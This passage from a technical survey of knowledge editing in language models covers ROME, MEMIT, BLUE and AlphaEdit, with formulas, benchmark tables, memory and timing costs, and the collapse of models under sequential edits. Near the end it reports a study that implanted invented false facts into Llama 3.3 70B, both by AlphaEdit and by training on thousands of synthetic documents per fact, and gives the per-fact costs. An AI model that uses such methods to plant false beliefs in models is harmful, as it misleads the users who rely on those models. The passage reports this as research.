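This $C$ describes a model that has used the direction $(1,0)$ four times and the direction $(0,1)$ once. The old matrix returns $(1,1)$ for the key, so the value must change by $(0,2)$. Since $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25,\,1)$, the denominator is $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$ and $\Lambda = (0,\,1.6)$. The new matrix is

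$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.4&2.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

It returns $(1,3)$ for the key, as required. The common direction $(1,0)$ now gives $(1,\,0.4)$, a disturbance of 0.4, and the rare direction $(0,1)$ gives $(0,\,2.6)$, a disturbance of 1.6. A formula that ignored $C$ would disturb both directions by 1, for a total squared error of 5 over the five old keys. ROME's total is $4 \times 0.4^2 + 1.6^2 = 3.2$.

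The change has rank one because it is a column times a row, like the gradient for a single token. On CounterFact, ROME scored 99.9 for reliability, 99.1 for generalisation and 78.9 for locality with GPT-J, whose locality before editing was 83.0. A version of MEND trained on CounterFact did as well on reliability and generalisation with GPT-2 XL, but scored only 5.5 for locality because it also gave the new answer for neighbouring subjects.

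Longer generated texts showed effects that these scores don't measure. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as a physician and did not move Robert Millikan, another physicist, into medicine, but it also stated that Curie invented the first vaccine. Fifteen volunteers compared texts generated after ROME edits with texts generated after constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's texts as more consistent with the new fact, but found them somewhat less fluent. Meng and colleagues describe ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge and as unsuited to large-scale use. It edits one fact at a time and in one direction, so linking Seattle to the Space Needle and the Space Needle to Seattle takes two edits.

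### MEMIT: many facts and several layers

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the calculation to thousands of facts. Their method, MEMIT, puts the new keys into the columns of a matrix $K_1$ and the wanted values into the columns of $M_1$. It then looks for the matrix with the smallest total squared error on the old and new pairs together. The change to the old matrix $W_0$ is

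$$\Delta = RK_1^\top(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W_0K_1.$$

The columns of $R$, called residuals, are the changes in value still needed to store the new facts. $C_0$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over a sample of text, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that sets how strongly to protect the old pairs. MALMEN later used almost the same formula, with a multiple of the identity matrix in place of $C_0$.

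ROME's formula fits the new fact exactly, while MEMIT's fits it only approximately so as to disturb old associations less. In the two-dimensional example, with $C_0 = C$, MEMIT returns about $(1,\,2.1)$ for the key instead of $(1,3)$, and it disturbs the two old directions by only 0.2 and 0.9. This may explain why ROME generalised better with few edits, while MEMIT had slightly better locality.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, in the hope that small changes to many matrices do less harm than a large change to one. On GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, counting from zero. For each fact, the program first finds a hidden state $z_i$ at layer 8 that produces the new answer, much as ROME finds its value. It then works upwards. At layer $l$, with $L = 8$ as the last layer in the range, the residual for fact $i$ is

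$$r_i^l = \frac{z_i - h_i^L}{L - l + 1},$$

where $h_i^L$ is the current hidden state at layer 8. Layer 3 therefore receives a sixth of the gap. The program updates that layer, runs the model again to measure the gap that remains, and gives a fifth of it to layer 4. Layer 8 receives whatever is left. Later papers call this step residual distribution.

The original tests, from October 2022, went up to 10,000 CounterFact edits. Fluency measures how varied the model's text is and drops when the model repeats itself.

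| Model and method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 294 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618 |
| ROME, one fact after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 590 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 620 |
| GPT-NeoX, unedited | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 620 |
| MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 606 |

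CounterFact's lenient test only compares two answers, so ROME's scores of about 50 are no better than chance. MEND's locality is high because its edits barely changed the model. Fine-tuning produced the new answers but ruined the model's ability to write. The 10,000 edits to GPT-J took MEND 98 seconds, fine-tuning 29 minutes, MEMIT 7.4 hours and ROME 12.3 hours. MEMIT spent most of its time finding the hidden states one after another, although this could be done in parallel.

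MEMIT also worked on true facts. Meng and colleagues used it to add the results of the November 2022 US elections to GPT-J, with 100% reliability and 94% generalisation. In another trial, GPT-J placed 53% of 289 stars in the right constellation before editing and 86% afterwards.

In all these tests, MEMIT made its edits in a single batch. They did not cover models that receive a new batch every week, and Thede and colleagues later saw MEMIT collapse in that setting.

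### The case against spreading the change

*Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces part of MEMIT's problems to residual distribution. MEMIT calculates the wanted change at the last layer of its range and gives the earlier layers fractions of it. This assumes that a vector that works at layer 8, for example, also points the right way at layer 3. The paper tested this on Llama-3-8B, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL by replacing the output of one feed-forward block at a time. The probability of the new answer rose by less than 0.1 with the vector that MEMIT assigns to the first layer in its range, but by nearly 1 with a vector calculated directly for that layer.

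This comparison is somewhat unfair to MEMIT, since a sixth of a change is not meant to succeed alone. The directions of the vectors provide a better argument, because a wrong direction is an error even if the size is right. The further a layer was from the last one, the less its assigned output resembled the output calculated for it directly.

Li and colleagues also derive an upper bound, proportional to the distance $L - l$, on the error in the weights. The bound is looser than necessary, because a tighter one follows from their definitions, with $L-l$ replaced by $(L-l)/(L-l+1)$, which is always less than 1. The mismatch they measured between the vectors is therefore more convincing than the theorem.

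They then calculated a separate residual for every layer, starting from the lowest, and counted the optimisation steps each layer needed. On Llama-3-8B, the five layers took 25, 11, 0.6, 0 and 0 steps on average. Two layers accounted for nearly all the steps, so their method, BLUE (Boundary Layer Update), edits only two layers, the first and last of the usual range (layers 4 and 8 in Llama-3-8B), and calculates the residual for each one directly.

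Li and colleagues added BLUE to four locate-then-edit methods and made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. Performance improved by 35.59% on average, and 86 of 96 scores went up. The gains were very uneven. These are the CounterFact results for MEMIT:

| Model | Version | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT with BLUE | 99.6 | 94.1 | 83.8 |
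| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT with BLUE | 99.7 | 96.9 | 74.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 94.7 | 85.8 | 60.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT with BLUE | 98.3 | 88.7 | 67.1 |

BLUE made MEMIT usable on Llama-3-8B, but on GPT-J it mainly improved locality. AlphaEdit, which already limits damage by projecting each change away from the stored keys, gained less. On Llama-3-8B, its reliability rose from 98.9 to 99.9 and locality from 67.9 to 75.2. The scores without BLUE come from the AlphaEdit paper rather than new runs, so differences in set-up may account for some of the smaller gains. In a separate test of general abilities, Llama-3-8B lost almost all of its performance on six language tasks after 3,000 edits with MEMIT, but kept most of it when MEMIT was combined with BLUE.

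The MEMIT paper had found that editing more layers improved all three scores. Both results can be right, because the MEMIT experiment varied only how many layers shared one residual and did not test calculating a separate residual for each layer.

### Choosing the layer and the batch size

In *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024) chose a layer by trial instead of causal tracing. They made 1,000 CounterFact edits, one at a time, at every layer of Llama-3-8B. Layer 1, the second from the bottom, gave the best results, with ROME scoring 100 for reliability, 98 for generalisation and 86 for locality. MEMIT scored almost the same when it edited only that layer. An early layer was also best for Llama-2, for which Yao and colleagues had recommended layer 5.

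Yoon and colleagues then edited only layer 1 and varied the batch size. Larger batches generally led to lower scores, especially for locality. For 4,096 edits in total, four batches of 1,024 worked better overall than one batch of 4,096 or many small batches. The single large batch had lower reliability and generalisation but preserved neighbouring facts better. However, they had tuned $\lambda$ at a batch size of 1,024, which may have favoured that size. They also edited only one matrix, and a method that spreads its edits over several may tolerate larger batches.

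### Does it help to know where a fact is stored?

Meng and colleagues checked their choice of layer by applying ROME at layers throughout GPT-2 XL. Edits generalised best in the middle layers, which causal tracing had also identified. Both results were averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether editing an individual fact works better at the layer where tracing locates that fact.

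They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and measured the tracing effect and edit success for each fact at each of nine layers. The tracing effect was the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored the feed-forward outputs around that layer. Edit success was the rise in the new answer's probability after a ROME edit at that layer, as a share of the largest possible rise. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at the sixth layer, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

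ROME's high success rate limits what we can conclude from these numbers. It averaged 99% at the sixth layer, leaving little variation for tracing to predict, and stayed above 96% at every layer tested except the last. So the large share of variance explained by the choice of layer may mostly reflect failures at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other measures of success, another model (GPT-2 XL), another dataset (zsRE), and other editing methods (MEMIT and fine-tuning). They also tested other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these goals and methods, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

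Tracing helped most with a task designed to resemble it, making the model give the true answer despite noise in the subject. Even there, it added only about 3 points.

Hase and colleagues explain that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Since every layer adds to the hidden state, an addition at one layer can outweigh those at others. Suppose four layers add 1, 5, 2 and 0 to the score for "Ankara". Tracing would point to the second layer, yet an edit that adds 20 to the score for "Glasgow" could succeed at any of the four. ROME's second step searches for such a vector. Causal tracing finds where information travels during normal recall, whereas editing requires a layer where new information can outweigh the old. They acknowledge that this explanation is incomplete. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so the layer where information enters should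 matter.

Causal tracing still has some use despite their result, because it directed attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. But it does not pick the best layer for a given fact, and later work mostly agrees. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used a variant of ROME to compare the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for a whole dataset. On the WikiBio dataset with GPT-2 XL, reliability was 0.89 with a separate layer for each fact, 0.83 with the best fixed layer and 0.69 with the layer that causal tracing selected. WikiBio was one of the harder cases for a fixed layer. In most of the other cases they report, the best fixed layer came within three points of the best possible score.

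The location can also depend on the prompt's wording and the type of model. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The rank correlation between tracing results and edit success across layers was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other, where edits worked well over a much wider range of layers.

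Researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) picks the range with the largest total effect for each model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) combines tracing with a trial of eight candidate ranges on 1,000 facts, which is safer than tracing alone. Trial was also used for LocFT-BF, a fine-tuning method, in a search of 160 possible sites.

The case for tracing may be stronger when an edit concerns more than a single fact. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced a rule's formula and description to layers 2 to 4 of GPT-J and instances of the rule to layers 13 to 15, and its method edits the two groups of layers separately. Hase and colleagues had tested only short factual prompts and warned that other kinds of knowledge might behave differently.

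The best defence of localisation, *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), concedes the critics' main point. It found that fine-tuning the components selected by causal tracing often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model, and sometimes worse. The paper argues that because tracing measures effects on the output, it favours components that turn knowledge into an answer. Editing those components can change the answer but leave the old fact in earlier layers, where a different kind of question may still bring it out.

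They looked instead for the layers where the model retrieves the fact. For 1,567 athletes, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each athlete's sport from the hidden states, and selected the feed-forward blocks where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then taught Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes by fine-tuning only the selected weights. As a control, they fine-tuned a similar number of weights chosen by causal tracing.

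The difference appeared when Guo and colleagues switched to multiple-choice questions, where edits to the lookup layers produced the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often than edits anywhere else. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. As much as 63% of the old knowledge returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. The probes suggest this happened because the early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly after the tracing-guided edits.

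These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who measured whether the new answer replaces the old one on short prompts, which edits to many different layers can achieve. Guo and colleagues tested whether the old answer was still somewhere in the model, and found that this depended on the location of the edit. They fine-tuned on at most 64 individual facts at a time and did not use ROME for this evidence. When they reassigned all the players of one sport to golf, most choices of layer did about equally well. They also needed a separate analysis for each dataset to find the lookup layers. Probes worked for the sports data because there were only three sports to tell apart, but CounterFact has hundreds of possible answers, so they had to trace the paths between individual components instead.

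## What one edit costs on models of 8 and 70 billion parameters

Comparisons of the resources that editing methods use often leave out preparation, such as the search for lookup layers. The edit itself also takes memory and time, and some methods slow down every later answer. Suppose an engineer wants Llama-3-8B to place Gazi University in Glasgow. The four main options are to fine-tune all the weights, fine-tune one down-projection matrix, calculate the weight change as ROME does, or use a trained editor.

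### Memory during the edit

Llama-3-8B has 8.03 billion weights and 32 layers. According to Meta's published dimensions, each layer's down-projection matrix turns a key of 14,336 numbers into a value of 4,096 numbers, so it has 4,096 × 14,336 = 58.7 million weights, or 0.7% of the model. In the 70-billion-parameter version, keys have 28,672 numbers and values have 8,192, so the matrix has 235 million weights, or 0.3% of the model.

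Every option starts with loading the whole model, which at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight takes 16 GB for the 8B model and 141 GB for the 70B model. In a common arrangement with Adam, the usual optimiser, each trained weight takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight itself, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for Adam's two running averages. Full fine-tuning therefore needs about 128 GB for the 8B model and 1,130 GB for the 70B model. Training only one matrix of 58.7 million weights adds 14 bytes for each of those weights, or 0.8 GB, to the memory needed to load the model.

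A ROME-type edit trains no weights but needs the keys' covariance $C$. In the 8B model, $C$ has 14,336² entries per layer, which take 0.8 GB at 32 bits each. In the 70B model, it takes 3.3 GB per layer. Training the matrix happens to take exactly the same amount of memory in both models. Training needs 14 bytes per weight, and because the key is 3.5 times as long as the value, $C$ has 3.5 entries of 4 bytes for each weight.

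Wang and colleagues report that trained editors for Llama-3-8B have 152.8 million weights in the MEND style and 142.5 million in the MALMEN style. HiEdit's layer-selecting network adds 4.8 million, bringing the total to at most 2% of the language model's size. Most of an editor's weights are in thin matrices whose size grows with the length of the vectors they process. Those vectors are twice as long in the 70B model, so an editor of the same rank would have about 300 million weights, or 0.4% of the model's size.

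| Method | Memory, 8B model | Memory, 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning with Adam | 128 GB | 1,130 GB |
| Fine-tuning one down-projection matrix | 17 GB | 144 GB |
| ROME-type edit to one layer | 17 GB | 144 GB |
| MEMIT, with five covariances loaded at once | 20 GB | 158 GB |
| Using a trained editor (32-bit) | 17 GB | 142 GB |

These totals leave out the model's intermediate results and temporary copies of matrices. Even so, full fine-tuning of the 70B model would need at least fifteen 80 GB GPUs. The other methods could fit on two, though MEMIT would probably have to load its covariances one at a time.

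Published measurements are often higher. *OneEdit* (2024) reports that ROME and MEND need at least 30 GB of memory on a 7B model. Loading such a model at 32 bits would take about 27 GB, which may explain most of the difference. *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes its method as the only one that can edit a 7B model on a 24 GB consumer GPU. By the calculations above, a one-layer ROME edit should also fit on that GPU if the model is loaded at 16 bits, so the claim is probably about existing software.

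### Why small edits are not proportionally cheap

Passing one token through a model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight. For Llama-3-8B, that is about 15 billion operations, excluding the input embeddings, which are only looked up. Full fine-tuning triples this to 45 billion, because the backward pass computes gradients for both the hidden states and the weights.

Now suppose the engineer trains only the down-projection matrix in layer 22, counting from zero. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) chose this matrix for this model in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*. The token must still pass through all 32 layers to produce an answer. The gradient must then pass back through the output matrix and the nine layers above layer 22, which takes another 5 billion operations. Computing the gradient for the matrix itself adds only 0.1 billion. The total is about 20 billion, so training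 0.7% of the weights takes 45% of the arithmetic needed to train them all. Training a matrix in layer 5 would take about 60%, because the gradient would pass back through more layers.

Measured savings are larger than this but still far from proportional to the reduction in trained weights. With the same software library, Yang and colleagues needed 0.21 seconds per zsRE edit for full fine-tuning and 0.04 seconds for one matrix, so training 137 times fewer weights made each edit about five times faster. This exceeds the saving in arithmetic, probably because in full fine-tuning Adam also has to update eight billion weights and their running averages at every step. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) reports a smaller gain on models with about 3 billion parameters, where a version of AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, that edits fewer weights took 3.8 seconds per edit instead of 4.8.

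Calculated edits also run the model many times, because they search for a value that produces the new answer. If MEMIT uses six versions of a 20-token prompt and searches for a hidden state at layer 8, each step of the search takes about 3 trillion operations. Solving the equations for one layer's new matrix also takes about 3 trillion operations (roughly 14,336³). But the search needs about 25 steps for every fact, while one solution per layer serves a whole batch. Solving the equations usually requires higher precision, which makes each operation slower, but the search is still likely to take the most time in a large batch.

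### Seconds per edit

*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports timings for methods close to the engineer's four options, for ten zsRE edits on LLaMA2-Chat-7B. According to *Learning to Edit* (2024), an earlier paper on the same project, the full fine-tuning baseline trains all parameters with Adam, and the local fine-tuning baseline trains the feed-forward block of a single layer.

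| Method | Making ten edits | Answering afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 59.4 s | 1.36 s |
| Fine-tuning one feed-forward block | 15.7 s | 1.41 s |
| ROME | 197.1 s | 1.58 s |
| MEND, after training | 9.1 s | 1.49 s |

ROME was the slowest method at about 20 seconds per edit, more than three times as long as full fine-tuning, although it changes only one matrix. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reports similar speeds on Llama-3-8B, where ten edits took 211 seconds with ROME and 183 with MEMIT.

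The edited models should all answer at the same speed, because these methods change values in existing matrices and add no new ones. The small differences in the last column may come from differences in answer length. An engineer can merge LoRA's adapters into the original matrices after training, which removes the extra computation. Putting the new fact in the prompt takes no editing time but makes every input longer, and answering took 1.60 seconds in the same test. WISE keeps its edits in a side memory and uses a router to determine when to use it, which adds some computation to every question.

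Yang and colleagues timed more recent methods on Llama-3-8B. Their own method, LocFT-BF, fine-tunes one site on many edits together. The figures are seconds per edit, averaged over 3,000 edits.

| Method | zsRE | CounterFact | WikiBigEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 9.90 | 9.34 | 10.39 |
| AlphaEdit | 12.31 | 10.60 | 14.18 |
| WISE | 14.42 | 12.18 | 15.14 |
| RLEdit | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| UltraEdit | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
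| LocFT-BF | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

The three slow methods run an optimisation for each edit. UltraEdit needs only one forward and one backward pass per edit and then applies a formula, while RLEdit passes the gradient to its trained editor. LocFT-BF trains repeatedly, but it processes many edits at once.

These averages do not show how long a single edit takes, because Yang and colleagues tuned the batch size separately for each method, and LocFT-BF goes through all its edits several times before any is final. At 0.27 seconds each, 3,000 edits take 13.5 minutes. If corrections arrive one at a time, Yang and colleagues suggest either retraining on all the accumulated edits each time or collecting new edits into small batches. With retraining, the 3,000th edit would take 13.5 minutes, or two minutes with their faster implementation. The ten-edit timings are a better guide for one edit to an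 unedited model.

### Preparation before the first edit

To estimate $C$, the original procedure collects about 44 million keys from Wikipedia for each edited layer, one per token. On a single 48 GB GPU, this takes six hours per layer for GPT-J and eight for Llama-2-7B, or 36 and 40 hours for all the layers that MEMIT edits. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures and shows that nearly all of this work is unnecessary.

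Their argument starts from the matrix that MEMIT has to invert, $C_0 + K_1K_1^\top$. Each sampled or new key adds a rank-one term to this matrix. If keys have $d_k$ dimensions, the matrix is invertible only if at least $d_k$ of the keys are linearly independent. A single edit supplies one key, so the sample must supply at least $d_k - 1$. For Llama-3-8B that is 14,335 keys, about 0.03% of 44 million.

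With only the minimum number of keys, editing scores fell, and on Llama-2-7B the matrix sometimes had no inverse because the sampled keys were not independent. With twice the minimum, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J scored almost the same as with the full sample. For GPT-J, that is about 32,000 keys, less than 0.08% of the full sample. Llama-2-7B needed ten times the minimum, or 0.25% of the full sample, to come reliably close to the full-sample result. MEMIT also needed a small regularising term on Llama-2-7B for batches of fewer than ten edits. Gupta and colleagues recommend ten times the minimum in general, which is less than 0.4% of the full sample for the models they tested.

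For Llama-3-8B, this recommendation requires 143,360 keys. If the time per key grows in proportion to model size, collecting them would take about two minutes per layer on the same type of GPU. The 70B model would need 286,720 keys and about half an hour of GPU time per layer, compared with 84 hours for the full 44 million. Gupta and colleagues tested models only up to 7B, with batches of up to 1,024 edits. They did not test sequential editing or measure general capability after the edits, which are important omissions because $C$ is meant to protect what the model already does.

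A trained editor needs a training run instead of this sampling, and MEND's run on GPT-J took more than seven hours. Each new model needs its own sampling or training run, because the keys and gradients change with the weights.

Fine-tuning one matrix requires no covariance or editor, but the matrix has to be chosen first. The search for LocFT-BF tested 160 sites with 1,000 edits each. At 0.27 seconds per edit, that would take about 12 hours, not counting the tests after each run. Yang and colleagues thought an exhaustive search would take too much computation for a 72B model, so they reused the site they had found in the 7B model of the same family. They tried both the same layer number and the same relative depth, which for the seventh of 28 layers is the twentieth of 80.

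### Can calculated edits scale past 7B?

Methods such as ROME and AlphaEdit store a covariance matrix for each edited layer. For one layer of the 70B model, it takes 3.3 GB, or 2% of the memory for the model itself. AlphaEdit also stores a projection matrix of the same size, which brings its total to about 7 GB per edited layer. These sizes do not support Yang and colleagues' argument that the matrices make it practically infeasible to scale such methods to larger models.

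Computing time does not rule out larger models either. The computation needed to solve the equations grows with the cube of the key length, so it is eight times greater for the 70B model than for the 8B model. Passing a token through the 70B model takes about nine times as much computation as passing one through the 8B model, so solving the equations takes about the same share of the work in both.

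A different form of the calculation can make it cheaper still. *EvoEdit*, which like AlphaEdit projects its changes away from stored keys, uses an algebraic rule called the Woodbury identity to rewrite the update as

$$\Delta = R\,(K^\top PK + I)^{-1}K^\top P.$$

$K$ holds the new keys, $R$ holds the changes their values still need, and $P$ is the projection matrix. The matrix to invert now has one row per edit in the batch instead of one per number in the key. For the 70B model, that means 100 rows instead of 28,672 for a batch of 100 edits, and a single number for one edit. The reported speedup over existing methods is at most 3.5 times, which is plausible if other steps, such as the search for values, take much of the time.

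Researchers had already edited a larger model this way in 2022, when they tested MEMIT on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) extends its tests of weight-changing methods to models of 13 and 14 billion parameters. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues applied AlphaEdit to Llama 3.3 70B. They turned each of 24 invented stories into a list of single-sentence edits and, in further tests, used many different rewrites of each sentence. They used 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text to find the directions that AlphaEdit should not change. Even at 15 tokens per sample, these would supply 300,000 keys, slightly more than ten times the key length.

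This disproves the claim that calculated edits are impractical to run on models larger than 7B, but it doesn't show how much time or memory they need, because Slocum and colleagues report neither for AlphaEdit. They also say they edited the up-projection matrix, whereas AlphaEdit normally changes the down-projection. If that description is accurate, the keys had only 8,192 numbers and the covariance matrix took 0.27 GB.

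Software may be a bigger obstacle than the mathematics. A 70B model has to be split across GPUs, and Yang and colleagues mention that technical constraints make most editing methods hard to run in parallel. They tested RLEdit and UltraEdit only on models up to 14B, but tested LocFT-BF up to 72B.

Slocum and colleagues obtained deeper changes with a method that takes far more computation. For each false fact, they had another model write 40,000 documents consistent with it, about 20 million tokens in total, and trained LoRA adapters on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Writing the documents cost about $80 per fact with Claude Haiku 3.5, or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. If the web pages were about as long as the documents, training took roughly 10¹⁹ operations, or eight hours on one GPU running at 400 trillion operations per second. That is more than ten thousand times as many operations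 as MEMIT's search for a single edit on the same model, although each false fact needed a list of such edits.

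## Thousands of edits in sequence (AlphaEdit and UltraEdit)

A company that corrects its model every week keeps adding edits to the same weights. Each edit may be nearly harmless by itself, but the damage adds up, and with ROME and MEMIT it eventually ruins the model. AlphaEdit and UltraEdit are the best-known attempts to prevent this. AlphaEdit restricts the directions in which an edit may change a weight matrix, while UltraEdit adjusts each change using running averages over all the edits so far.

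### How ROME and MEMIT collapse

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made CounterFact edits one at a time to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. As the edits accumulated, the researchers tested whether the newest edits had worked, whether the model still gave the new answers from earlier edits, and how well it did on four short language tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive.

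At first, nearly every ROME edit succeeded, but the model slowly lost earlier edits, its answers about neighbouring subjects changed, and its scores on the language tasks declined. Testing only the latest edit would have missed this damage. Then, after between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit ruined the model. It lost almost all the earlier edits, failed the language tasks and no longer responded properly to further edits. With MEMIT, GPT-J lasted for about 1,400 edits and lost about a third as many facts as with ROME. GPT-2 XL, however, lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before it collapsed.

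Gupta and colleagues call the fatal edits disabling edits. With ROME, these edits ruined the model even when applied first, and they moved the weights about 400 times as far as ordinary edits did. The paper describes this as a fundamental limitation of ROME, but the same group's later work, *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), traced it to an inconsistency in the code, which used two different versions of the key in one formula. That inconsistency does not explain the gradual forgetting or MEMIT's collapse. The edit that broke the model under MEMIT did not break it when applied first, so the whole sequence of edits must have caused the damage.

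The number of separate weight updates seems to matter more than the number of facts. Meng and colleagues made 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J in one MEMIT batch, with 96.7% reliability. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports zero reliability after 20,000 edits in batches of 100.

One reason is that the edited matrix keeps growing. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing*, analyse the simplest rank-one update, which ignores the covariance $C$. If $\|W\|^2$ is the sum of the matrix's squared entries, edit number $n$ changes it by

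$$\|W_n\|^2 - \|W_{n-1}\|^2 = \frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2 - \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}.$$

The update changes the matrix's response only along the direction of the key $k$, so the growth in $\|W\|^2$ depends on how much longer the new value is than the old one. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the old matrix is the identity, with $\|W\|^2 = 2$, and the value for the key $(1,1)$ has to change from $(1,1)$ to $(1,3)$. This raises $\|W\|^2$ by $(10-2)/2 = 4$, to 6. A larger matrix tends to return longer values, and the search for the next edit's value starts from these and makes them longer still. On Llama-3-8B and GPT-J, the measured growth was close to exponential.

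Liu and colleagues then rescaled every new value to the typical length of new values in the unedited model. On Llama-3-8B, this delayed MEMIT's collapse on CounterFact from 400 edits to 1,500. AlphaEdit, which had collapsed at about 4,000 edits, now lasted through all 20,877 in the test. Since they changed only the length of the values, this is good evidence that growth in length causes much of the damage. It cannot be the only cause, because MEMIT still collapsed.

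### AlphaEdit's protected directions

MEMIT balances the success of new edits against damage to old keys, so every batch may do a little damage. AlphaEdit tries to prevent this damage. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) describes the method and repeats its tests. AlphaEdit collects keys from ordinary text in a matrix $K_0$ and finds the directions that these keys do not use, called a null space. A projection matrix $P$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the unused directions and deletes the rest, so $PK_0 = 0$. If every change to the weights has the form $\tilde\Delta P$, no change can affect the protected keys.

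Suppose the protected key is $(1,0)$ and the edit is the same as before, with key $(1,1)$ and a value that must change from $(1,1)$ to $(1,3)$. Then

$$P = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad P\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The edit may change only the second column of the matrix. Adding 2 to the bottom-right entry is enough:

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat W\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat W\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

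The edit succeeds and leaves the protected key's value unchanged, whereas ROME's update changed it by 0.4. But the value of the unprotected key $(0,1)$ now changes by 2 instead of 1.6.

Suppose the next edit has the key $(2,0)$, which lies in the protected direction. Since $P(2,0) = (0,0)$, the product $\tilde\Delta P(2,0)$ is zero for every $\tilde\Delta$, so the edit is impossible. If a key is only close to the protected direction, the edit is possible but needs a large change. For the key $(1,\,0.1)$, changing the value by $(0,2)$ means adding 20 to the bottom-right entry.

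Edits can also use up the free directions. After projection, the keys $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$ become $(0,1)$ and $(0,2)$, so any update changes the second key's value by twice as much as the first's. One free direction therefore allows only one independent edit. A key in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 numbers, which allows far more independent edits, but still a finite number.

For a batch of edits, the full update is

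$$\Delta = RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

As in MEMIT, $K_1$ holds the new keys and $R$ holds the remaining changes to their values. $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits. The formula penalizes changes to those edits but still allows them. The $\lambda$ term limits the size of the update. In the example, with $\lambda = 1$ and no earlier edits, the bottom-right entry rises by only 1, so the model makes half the intended change.

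The guarantee is weaker in a real model. Ordinary keys use almost every direction at least slightly, so AlphaEdit has to treat rarely used directions as unused. Its sample also cannot include every key that matters. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, Suresh and Hariharan measured 99.3% reliability, close to the 98.9% in the original paper. But locality had fallen from 89.5% to 69.0%, so many answers about neighbouring subjects had changed.

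### AlphaEdit past 2,000 edits

Later tests of AlphaEdit on longer sequences contradict each other. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own method in *MEMOIR*, and Yang and colleagues tested it for LocFT-BF. The table shows AlphaEdit's reliability on zsRE in these tests, in percent.

| Test | Edits | Batch size | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
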